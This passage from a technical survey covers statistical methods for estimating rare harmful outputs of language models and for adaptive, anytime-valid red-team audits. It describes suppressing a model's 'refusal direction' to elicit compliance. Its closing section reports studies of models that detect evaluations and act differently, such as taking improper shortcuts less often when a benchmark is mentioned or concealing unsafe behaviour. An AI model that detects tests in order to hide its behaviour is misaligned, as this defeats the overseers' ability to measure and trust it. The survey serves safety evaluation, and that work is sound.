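Angell and colleagues create the proposal by weakening the target model's tendency to refuse. They run 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through the model and average its activations, the internal numbers it computes, over each set. The difference between the two averages is a "refusal direction". Removing part of this direction from the activations while the model writes makes the model more likely to comply.

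Two other settings keep the proposal close to the target model. The tester can let the altered model write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest, so the ratio is 1 for every later token. The tester can also average the two models' probabilities at each token. If the average weights both models equally, no token's ratio can exceed 2.

Angell and colleagues choose the settings adaptively. They first sample outputs for a tenth of the requests under many random settings. They then weight each output by how likely the target model was to produce it, and pick the settings under which the harmful outputs are most probable. In their tests, these settings gave more accurate estimates than a range of fixed steering strengths.

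Importance sampling estimates from 1,000 outputs per request generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimate that the method reduces the work by a factor of 10–20, not counting the work of building the proposal. They also tried it on 20 leading questions that might prompt a model to flatter the user and 20 that might prompt it to invent facts. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with flattery, the rarer of the two behaviours.

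These checks support the method for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, where 10,000 direct outputs contain one failure on average. The comparison also excludes every request whose direct outputs contained no failures. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of staying in the comparison, and if it stays, its direct estimate is at least ten times too high.

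The paper also reports much smaller probabilities that direct samples of this size cannot check. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, it estimates that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million outputs, but 28% of the time for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. The effect of rewording is easier to confirm. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 direct outputs each, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the risk when users word the same request differently.

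As in active testing, a judge's false alarm can get a large weight. If an ordinary refusal is ten times as probable under the target model as under the proposal, wrongly flagging it once in 1,000 sampled outputs would add 0.01 to the estimate. If the true failure probability is one in 10,000, that error is 100 times as large as the true value.

The method also requires access to the target model's weights, so most outside testers cannot use it on a commercial model. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend it to conversations and to models that reason before answering, but they tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason first.

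### Rare prompts and adaptive splitting

An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), studied outputs that only rare prompts trigger. Wu and Hilton switched off the randomness in the models' outputs and drew random prompts from eight artificial sources, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The models were tiny, with one to four layers, and the event was a harmless one, the model producing a particular next token. The researchers used 4.3 billion runs to measure the events' probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

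One approach, importance sampling, favours prompts that push the model towards the chosen token. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. Its main version splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts. This can turn 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

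Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than extrapolation, and both better than direct sampling. They were still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find a prompt that causes the event, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

In July 2026, a third approach joined the comparison. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of common ones. Let s be the chosen token's lead over its strongest competitor, so that the event happens when s reaches zero. With rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to Lₖ, the probability is

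P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ Lₖ)

The method starts with 2,000 activations and sets the first threshold so that the top 40% pass. It discards those that fail and copies the rest until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that would lower its score below the threshold, and uses the new scores to set the next threshold. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by about 0.4, so 23 rounds bring it down to about 7 in 10 billion.

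The copies are activations rather than prompts, so the method must assume a distribution for them and may include some that no prompt can produce. With hexadecimal prompts, the hardest case, assuming a normal distribution made the estimates for 11 of 12 tokens at least 1,000 times too low. The default distribution, in which extreme values are more common, underestimated only one by that much.

Parulekar and Liu checked their estimates against the probabilities measured in the 4.3 billion runs. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in that many runs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. They therefore repeated the comparison without events that occurred fewer than 20 or 50 times.

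The result depended on how errors were scored. With roughly equal penalties for high and low estimates, splitting beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. With larger penalties for low estimates, extrapolation won because its estimates tend to be too high. Removing the events with the least reliable reference values weakened the case for splitting under the roughly equal penalties. Splitting kept its advantage when the score gave extra weight to the rarest events. Splitting also took 300–400 times as long to run as extrapolation.

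They also ran both methods five times on 264 tokens. Estimates for the same token usually agreed to within about 25%, but for splitting, the errors across tokens had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Close agreement between repeated runs is therefore little evidence that an estimate is accurate.

Importance sampling of prompts, the more accurate approach in 2024, did worst in this comparison because it often found no suitable prompt and returned zero. Two differences between the studies may explain the change. Wu and Hilton used the known probabilities to adjust each method's estimates, which replaced the zeros with usable values. Parulekar and Liu did not adjust the estimates, and they corrected an error in the code for activation extrapolation.

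### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A tester who has measured Q(x) on a sample of prompts may want to forecast how bad the worst of many more prompts will be. If a share F of the sample has a failure probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1% of the sample is above the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will be too.

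Angell and colleagues found that this worked well when they used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the rest, although both sets probably contained rewordings of the same requests. But if the tester takes F directly from the sample, the formula assigns zero probability to any prompt worse than the worst one in the sample.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extend the forecast beyond the sample. They convert each prompt's failure probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in nearly a straight line once the score is high enough. If one prompt in n has a score above ψₙ, then

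−ln n = aψₙ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and uses the line to find ψₙ for a larger n.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above one in 10,000. On the line through these two points, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by two-thirds, where p is the failure probability of the worst prompt. The forecast for p is 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. If the second failure probability had been one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 18% instead of 1.7%. A few extreme prompts can therefore change the forecast a great deal.

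To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which they could compute in a single pass through the model, without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

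The forecasts of the worst prompt were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

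In a smaller experiment that was closer to ordinary testing, the researchers drew at least 100 outputs per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an output as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably in part because the probabilities were higher, which left less room for error on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether more than half of the worst prompt's outputs would be harmful.

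Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but the fitted line depends only on the ten highest scores, so Jones and colleagues suggest that a tester could stop sampling prompts unlikely to produce one of them. They also propose using importance sampling to estimate each prompt's failure probability, a problem Angell and colleagues later worked on.

### Forecasts as a guide to spending

The forecasts can also help a red team choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing its prompts. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The red team wanted to find the single prompt most likely to produce a harmful answer. After seeing 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model, it had to spend the rest of its budget on one model.

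Across 223 combinations of budget, price and sample size, the forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, they were right 79% of the time. In one example, Sonnet's worst prompts were more effective than Haiku's and improved faster as the number of prompts grew, but the forecast correctly favoured ten times as many prompts from Haiku.

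The gain is modest, especially since the budget doesn't seem to include the initial prompts. In the most extreme combination, with 1,000 initial prompts from each model and Sonnet at ten times Haiku's price, the initial prompts cost as much as 11,000 Haiku prompts, while the budget they were meant to guide would buy 10,000.

### Time to the first unsafe output

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict how many outputs it will take for a prompt to produce an unsafe one. If the outputs are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, there is a 90% chance that the first 0.105/p are all safe. For p = 1/1,000, that is 105 outputs.

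Most tests end before any failure occurs. If 50 outputs are all safe, the tester learns only that the first failure would come after the 50th. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they developed survival analysis to deal with it.

The tester first trains a surrogate model to predict the time to failure from the prompt. Its predictions may be poor, so the tester calibrates them on a separate set of prompts. The aim is to give each prompt a lower bound on its time to failure, with the bound too high for no more than, say, 10% of prompts.

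The calibration budget will not usually stretch to every prompt. Let fᵢ be the number of outputs needed to check the surrogate's bound for prompt i, up to a fixed cap. The tester runs the prompt up to fᵢ times with probability πᵢ, stopping if an unsafe output appears, and otherwise does not run it at all. A shorter run might end before settling whether the bound was right, and a longer one would add nothing. Each prompt that does run gets the usual weight of 1/πᵢ. With n prompts and a budget of B outputs, the rule is to

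minimise (1/n) Σ 1/πᵢ, subject to Σ fᵢπᵢ ≤ B

The solution makes πᵢ proportional to 1/√fᵢ, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose two prompts need 100 and 400 outputs and the budget is 150. The rule runs the first with 50% probability and the second with 25%, for an average weight of 3. Splitting the expected outputs equally between the prompts would give probabilities of 75% and 19% and an average weight of 3.3. Under a simplifying assumption, Davidov and colleagues prove that the variance of the calibration increases linearly with the average weight.

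The tester can choose the number of runs for a prompt based on its wording but not on its outputs, because using the outputs would invalidate the calibration. The tester therefore allocates the budget using the surrogate's predictions and cannot move it between prompts as labels arrive.

In return, the method has a guarantee that does not depend on the surrogate's accuracy. If γ is the largest possible weight, then with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, the share of new prompts whose first unsafe output does not come before the bound is at least

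1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ)/n]

where α is the tolerated share of errors. With 20,000 calibration prompts, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the guaranteed share is about 87% if the largest weight is 1 and 81% if it is 5. The cap on fᵢ keeps the largest weight down.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 prompts, each the opening of a sentence. Llama 3.2 1B completed the sentences, and an automatic classifier checked the completions for toxic language. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget, while a simpler allocation that ignored the prompts gave invalid bounds at small budgets. But the budgets covered only calibration, and training the surrogate took 500 outputs for each of about 50,000 prompts, or roughly 25 million of the experiment's 30 million outputs.

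The guarantee holds on average across prompts, not within any particular group. If 5% of prompts concern weapons, the bounds could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 90% of prompts overall. For the same reason, a tester who selects the prompts with the highest bounds cannot assume that 90% of those bounds are right.

### Budgets for conversations and agents

An attack can also take several messages, each depending on the last reply. *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) introduces DAPRO, which divides a budget dynamically across such multi-turn evaluations.

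*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) builds on this work with a method for tasks that arrive one at a time. For each task, the method predicts an upper bound on the number of steps the agent will need to succeed, then sets the probability of running the task up to that bound. Unlike the calibration rule for single prompts, it adjusts its bounds after each task, raising them if the task exceeded its bound and usually lowering them if it did not. When a task is not run, the method uses the surrogate's estimate instead of a result. A correction applied to the tasks that are run keeps the feedback right on average even if those estimates are wrong.

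The method stays within the budget on average and guarantees a minimum average share of correct bounds, less a margin that depends on the results. In tests on software repair, document retrieval and instruction following, this share was closer to the 90% target than with a simpler weighted method, whose bounds were too cautious. Lotan and colleagues note that the same approach could bound the number of steps before an agent breaks a rule, but their experiments measured only successes.

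### What replaces the missing failures

The methods differ in what the tester has to take on trust, and in how much access to the target model they require.

| Method | Main assumption | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling of outputs | The proposal often produces every kind of failure that matters | Model weights |
| Importance sampling of prompts | The search reaches the prompts that fail | Model weights and the probability of each prompt |
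| Activation extrapolation and splitting | The fitted distribution holds for extreme activations | Model weights |
| Forecasting from the worst prompts | The highest scores follow a line, and future prompts come from the same source | Token probabilities or many outputs |
| Time to the first unsafe output | Future prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts | Many outputs |

Suppose a model complies with every harmful request that contains a certain code word and refuses all others, and the code word occurs in one prompt in a million. Importance sampling of outputs would correctly find almost no risk on ordinary prompts, and a forecast from 1,000 of those prompts would not account for the code word. The bounds on the time to the first unsafe output could be wrong for every prompt with the code word, and their guarantee would still hold. Importance sampling of prompts might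 find the code word if small changes to a prompt made compliance gradually more likely. Activation extrapolation or splitting might estimate the risk without finding the code word, but only if the activations it causes resemble extreme versions of ordinary ones.

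## When to stop testing and what an adaptive audit can prove

An adaptive tester often uses the results to decide when to stop, as well as what to test next. A red team may continue until it has enough failures to make its case, or stop once a few dozen tests have passed. Ordinary significance tests assume that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance, and they become unreliable otherwise. The quality of the search also matters, because a weak search can find as few failures as a strong one.

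### Why watching the results causes false alarms

Suppose a company requires a model to pass at least 80% of its tests, and the model's true score is exactly 80%. The tester calculates a p-value, which here is the probability of at least as many failures as observed if the true score were 80%. If the p-value is below 0.05, the tester reports that the model breaks the requirement, which is a false alarm because this model meets it.

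A tester who runs 20 tests and then calculates the p-value once has a 3% chance of a false alarm. That chance rises to 11% over the same 20 tests if the tester calculates the p-value after every test and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. Two failures in the first two tests are enough to cause a false alarm, and that alone happens 4% of the time.

Checking the results more often raises the false positive rate further. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated two-group studies and checked the results of each 100 times. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave false positives in 37.6% of studies. Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang explain in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) that a false positive is practically certain with unlimited data, because the p-value keeps fluctuating and eventually falls below any fixed threshold.

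A more cautious stopping rule does not fix this if it still depends on an ordinary p-value. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, tested a rule that stops only when the p-value is significant and the sample is large enough, by a standard formula, to detect the effect seen so far. With 10,000 observations, the rule still produced more than twice the intended rate of false alarms.

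### An e-process as a series of bets

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when the tester stops or how they choose the tests. It works like a gambler's bankroll. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets it, test after test, against the claim that the model's score is at least 80%.

To set the odds, the tester picks an alternative score, for example 50%. Each result multiplies the stake by the probability of that result under the alternative, divided by its probability at the required score. A failure multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a success multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the true score is 80%, the average multiplier is

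0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1

so the tester can expect neither to gain nor to lose. If the true score is higher, the tester loses on average. A large stake is therefore hard to explain unless the model falls short of the requirement.

Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, limits how often luck alone can produce a large stake. If the claim is true, then for any α between 0 and 1

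P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

In a fair game, at most 5% of gamblers who start with a stake of 1 can ever reach 20. If more did and then stopped, their money alone would bring the average above 1. So a tester who reports a problem only when the stake reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even when checking after every test.

In the example, three straight failures raise the stake to 15.6, and a fourth raises it to 39.1, which passes the threshold. Four failures and one success give a stake of 24.4, still above the threshold, but a second success lowers it to 15.3, which is below it.

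The alternative affects how quickly the tester can detect a real problem, but not the limit on false alarms. The table shows roughly how many tests it takes on average for the stake to reach 20.

| True score | Betting on 50% | Betting on 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 tests | 22 tests |
| 60% | 35 tests | 37 tests |
| 70% | The stake tends to shrink | 106 tests |

A tester who bets on a score of 50% will usually fail to detect a model that scores 70%, even though that model breaks the requirement. So a stake that stays low doesn't prove that the model is acceptable.

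Instead of choosing one alternative in advance, the tester can estimate the score from earlier results and update the bet before each test. The estimate must leave out the result being bet on. If it included the first result, a failure would give an estimated score of 0% and a multiplier of 1/0.2 = 5, while a success would give 100% and 1/0.8 = 1.25. At a true score of 80%, the average multiplier would be 2, so the tester's winnings would tend to grow even though the model is sound. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns about quantities that resemble this kind of evidence but lack the guarantee.

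*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) shows that these bets are formally equivalent to the adaptive designs that medical statisticians introduced more than 30 years ago. Suppose a two-stage trial has an overall false-alarm limit of 5%, and promising early results allow the second stage to use a limit of 20%. In betting terms, the first stage has raised the stake from 1 to 4. A significant result in the second stage multiplies the stake by 5, bringing it to exactly 20, and any other result reduces it to zero.

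Such a trial bets its whole stake on the last stage, so it can use its full allowance of false positives. An ordinary e-process bets more cautiously, and the one in Patra and Jha's simulation gave false positives in only 2.2% of studies. In return, a tester whose budget runs out at a stake of 12 can stop without losing any of it. Another team can continue from that stake and will reach the threshold if its own bets multiply it by 1.67.

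Testers can also use e-processes to decide when an average is precise enough. *CELEUS* (2026) uses them to keep a confidence interval valid after every label while a surrogate, whose scores stay fixed throughout, guides the choice of prompts. It stops once the interval is narrow enough.

### The model's null and the auditor's null

If the tester deliberately looks for difficult prompts, a run of failures says little about the average score. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, therefore ask what such a search can test. They set out two null hypotheses, which are claims that the results might refute:

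- The model's null is that no subgroup above a minimum size scores below the required threshold.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will find such a subgroup within a set budget and keep choosing failing subgroups from then on.

To test the model's null, the auditor picks a subgroup that looks weak, draws a prompt from it at random, and bets that the model will fail. If the model's null is true, every subgroup the auditor can choose scores at least 80%, so the bets stay fair no matter how the auditor uses earlier results to choose. Once the stake reaches 20, the auditor can reject the model's null, and the model has failed the audit.

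The model's null is strict because a subgroup can be any collection of prompts, however unnatural. Suppose the minimum size is 5% of all prompts, and a model always fails on 3% of prompts and never on the rest. Those prompts, together with another 2% that pass, form a subgroup with a score of 40%, so the model's null is false. If a model's result on each prompt never varies, the null can be true only if the model fails on at most 1% of all prompts. But an auditor can profit from such a subgroup only by predicting which prompts will fail, so in practice a rejection means that the failures followed some recognisable pattern.

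The auditor's null is harder to test because it is partly a claim about the future. Suppose the budget is 40 tests and the auditor has found nothing after 30. A failing subgroup might still turn up on test 39. The first 30 results could look the same either way, so any rule that declares a pass at test 30 would do so equally often in both cases. To keep wrong passes below 5%, the rule would have to keep all early passes below 5%. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can exceed this limit before the auditor has spent the budget.

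From then on, the auditor can bet in the opposite direction, on successes. With a required score of 80% and an alternative of 95%, each success multiplies the stake by 1.19 and each failure by 0.25. The stake reaches 20 after 18 straight successes, so a model with a budget of 40 could pass at test 57 at the earliest. Each failure raises the number of successes needed by about eight.

The two tests share a single 5% limit on errors because their null hypotheses can't both be true, although they can both be false.

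| Situation | Model's null | Auditor's null | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failing subgroup exists | True | False | Pass |
| A failing subgroup exists, and the auditor finds it and stays with failing subgroups | False | True | Fail |
| A failing subgroup exists, but the auditor does not settle on one | False | False | Pass or fail |

In the last row, a pass is not an error even though the model is flawed, because a pass refutes only the claim that this auditor would find the flaw. Strictly, it shows only that at least one of the subgroups the auditor chose after spending the budget met the requirement.

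A pass supports global robustness, meaning that no failing subgroup exists anywhere, only if the last row is impossible. Zhou and colleagues prove that this holds as the testing budget grows without limit, provided the auditor eventually settles on failing subgroups whenever any exist. Random sampling combined with a model that learns to predict scores can have this property, and so can some forms of the bandit search described earlier. But the proof doesn't establish how likely an auditor with 40 tests is to succeed, so a real audit needs separate evidence that its auditor is good at finding flaws.

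### How weak auditors passed flawed systems

Zhou and colleagues first tried their method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. They simulated right and wrong answers rather than running a language model, which let them control where the flaws were. The required score was 85%, and the flawed systems scored below that in chemistry.

| Simulated flaw | Chemistry score |
|---|---|
| Large | 25–40% |
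| Medium | 50–75% |
| Small | 60–77% |
| None | 92–96% |

They compared auditors over 100 simulated audits of up to 250 questions each. The adaptive auditor trained small neural networks to predict the score from each question's wording, and retrained them after every label. It concentrated on the questions with the lowest predicted scores, and explored when none clearly stood out. The weaker auditors fixed their sampling plan in advance. One sampled evenly across the known subject areas and education levels, and another based its plan on 30 separate questions and did not update it during the audit.

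The fixed plans were much worse at detecting the flaws and frequently passed flawed systems. These passes were correct by the definitions above, but a reader who took them as evidence of robustness would have been misled. An auditor who knew where the flaw was could reject the model's null after as few as 15–25 questions.

When the system had no flaw, all the methods passed it at high rates and none reported a flaw. The adaptive auditors needed substantially more questions to pass it because they kept finding the areas where it performed worst. A quick pass may therefore mean only that the auditor did not test the difficult areas.

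The betting method also mattered. An adaptive auditor may lose bets early on while it learns where to look. In the example with a required score of 80% and an alternative of 50%, if 18 of the first 20 tests passed, the stake would shrink to 0.0013, and the auditor would then need 11 straight failures to reach 20. If it had instead set aside a fiftieth of the original stake for bets starting at test 21, eight straight failures would be enough. The most powerful adaptive test spread the stake over possible starting points in this way and estimated the alternative from earlier results. Estimating the alternative generally helped on its own, but spreading the stake made little difference when the alternative was fixed.

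The second experiment used a real language-model system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from hospital notes. People had already labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with their labels 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in identifying high-priority patients. Eleven categories fell below the required score of 83%.

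The adaptive auditor started without the categories' scores but came to sample the weak ones more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. The same betting method was again the most powerful, and it needed the fewest labels of any method except one that was given some of the weak categories in advance. An auditor that tested the high-priority category and bet on its true score of 58% would need about 17 tests on average. If it sampled all the comparisons evenly instead, it would see a score of 88% and its stake would shrink.

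Neither experiment tested the hardest part of an audit, which is finding a small but dangerous weakness. Chemistry made up 42% of the GPQA questions, far more than the minimum subgroup size of 5%. In the hospital data, the disagreements alone made up 12% of the comparisons, so the model's null hypothesis was false before the audit began. All the auditors were automated, and neither experiment involved harmful requests. The results show that adaptive auditors can detect fairly large weaknesses quickly, but not how often they would miss a small one.

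If an auditor uses a generator to write prompts instead of drawing them from a pool, the size of a subgroup depends on how often the generator produces prompts from that subgroup, which may differ greatly from how often users send them. A passing result therefore applies only to the mix of prompts the generator produces.

### The most that a clean result can prove

Zhou and colleagues limit the chance of a wrong verdict, but a company also needs to know how much a clean result should change its estimate of the risk. Kaur addresses this with the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk within a given test budget.

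If the model fails each test with probability q₁ when its risk is elevated and q₀ when its risk is acceptable, the likelihood ratio for a clean result in n independent tests is

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

A ratio of 0.5 halves the odds that the risk is elevated, which is one bit of evidence for the lower rate. The table extends the earlier comparison on 520 prompts to other failure rates, with the acceptable rate set at half the elevated one.

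| Elevated failure rate | Evidence from no failures | Evidence from exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits for the lower rate | 0.88 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits for the lower rate | Almost 1 bit for the higher rate |

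At an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result cuts the odds by a factor of almost 14. Kaur stresses that this is stronger evidence than a single failure, but both results suggest a lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 tests. If the elevated rate is low enough, a single failure is instead evidence for it, and below about 0.13% a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result.

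How much evidence a company needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose it starts out considering the two levels of risk equally likely, and releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A clean result then has to cut the odds of the higher risk by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean benchmark cannot even halve the odds when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that testers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. The rare-event estimators in the previous section are one option, if their assumptions hold.

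### Why attack success alone is not evidence

The same formula applies to an adaptive red-team campaign if q₁ and q₀ are the chances that the whole campaign finds a harmful output. The table shows how much a clean result would prove under Kaur's illustrative rates.

| Procedure | Success rate at elevated risk | Success rate at acceptable risk | Evidence from a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 0.38 bits |
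| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 10% | 15.85 bits |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits |
| Any number of campaigns | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |

A red-teaming campaign might succeed 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, which cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, or 3.17 bits. A benchmark on which unsafe models fail 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models fail 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence.

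If the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both unsafe models and models with acceptable risk, the ratio is 1, and the result doesn't help the tester tell which kind they have, even when an attack succeeds. A successful attack still shows that the model can produce the harmful output, provided the judge was right, but a model with acceptable risk would probably have produced one too. Readers need the attack success rate for both kinds of model because the procedure's discrimination, the difference between how it performs on each kind, is what matters.

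A judge's mistakes can make a procedure unable to tell models apart. If a campaign counted any flagged output as a success, false alarms alone would give it a high success rate against every model after enough attempts.

### Dependent tests and unknown rates

These calculations require an accurate count of independent tests. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting the messages as 100 separate trials. A second trial requires repeating the whole campaign with another person, or at least a fresh random start, and using nothing from the first.

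Fixed benchmarks have a milder version of the problem because many of their prompts are variations on a template. If each template has m prompts and the correlation between their results is ρ, the effective sample size is roughly the number of prompts divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones if there are 10 per template, and about 153 if there are 25.

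The report Anthropic published with Claude 2 in 2023 counted failures by prompt. Four of 328 prompts led to a response that the evaluators judged more harmful than a refusal. The evaluators had sampled five responses per prompt, but the report did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. As Kaur points out, users receive responses, so the rate per response is more relevant, and it cannot be calculated from the published figures.

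E-processes allow the choice of each test to depend on all the earlier results, but they still require the next bet to be fair. Suppose a subgroup contains ten prompts, of which eight always pass and two always fail, and the auditor removes each prompt after testing it. If the first four pass, the remaining six have a pass rate of only 67%, and the average multiplier for the next bet is 1.25 instead of 1. An auditor can avoid this by returning tested prompts to the subgroup or by drawing from a population large enough that removing prompts has little effect on the pass rate.

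The success rates of a campaign also have to be measured. To estimate q₁, a tester needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous behaviour. Estimating q₀ requires models known to be acceptable, and it is harder to establish that a model is acceptable than that it is dangerous. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build suitable positive controls but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed against them.

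A few trial runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If a campaign succeeds against a positive control in nine out of ten runs, the 95% interval for q₁ extends from about 56% to nearly 100%. If q₁ is 56% and q₀ is still 10%, a clean result provides 1.0 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. If the only evidence for q₀ is one success in ten runs against acceptable models, q₀ could be as high as 45%. With q₁ at 56%, a clean result might then provide only 0.3 bits.

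### Models that detect a test

A positive control is a good guide only if the target model would respond to the campaign as the control does. A model that detects a test may behave differently during it, and then even a large, well-designed audit does not measure how the model behaves outside testing.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that this happens. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI and Apollo Research changed how much a model reasoned about being tested. Suppressing this reasoning increased the observed covert behaviour, and introducing it reduced that behaviour. Because the researchers controlled the reasoning, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

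An informal test of Claude Fable 5.2 found a similar effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice reports that the model took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by mentioning a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice describes these results as very tentative.

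Detection does not always make a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six OpenAI models respected warnings. All six did so less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

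Results from simulated robots are mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it appeared to suspect a test, compared with 39% of the others, but the paper found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one case, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the right answer, then carried out the instruction.

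A tester cannot correct for a model's detection of the test just by assuming that it behaves worse in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In the first case, a clean audit is weak evidence that the model will behave well in real use. In the second, a failing audit may reveal behaviour that would not occur in real use, although it is still valid evidence of how the model behaves under test conditions.

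Kaur's formula shows how even a small chance of concealment can weaken the evidence from clean campaigns. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of recognising every campaign and behaving exactly like an acceptable model in all of them. Otherwise, each campaign succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 10% for an acceptable model. One clean campaign then provides 1.8 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, instead of the 3.17 bits it would provide without concealment. Further clean campaigns can never raise the total above about 2.3 bits, because they cannot rule out that the model is hiding its behaviour. Treating five clean campaigns as independent, at 3.17 bits each, would give 15.85 bits.

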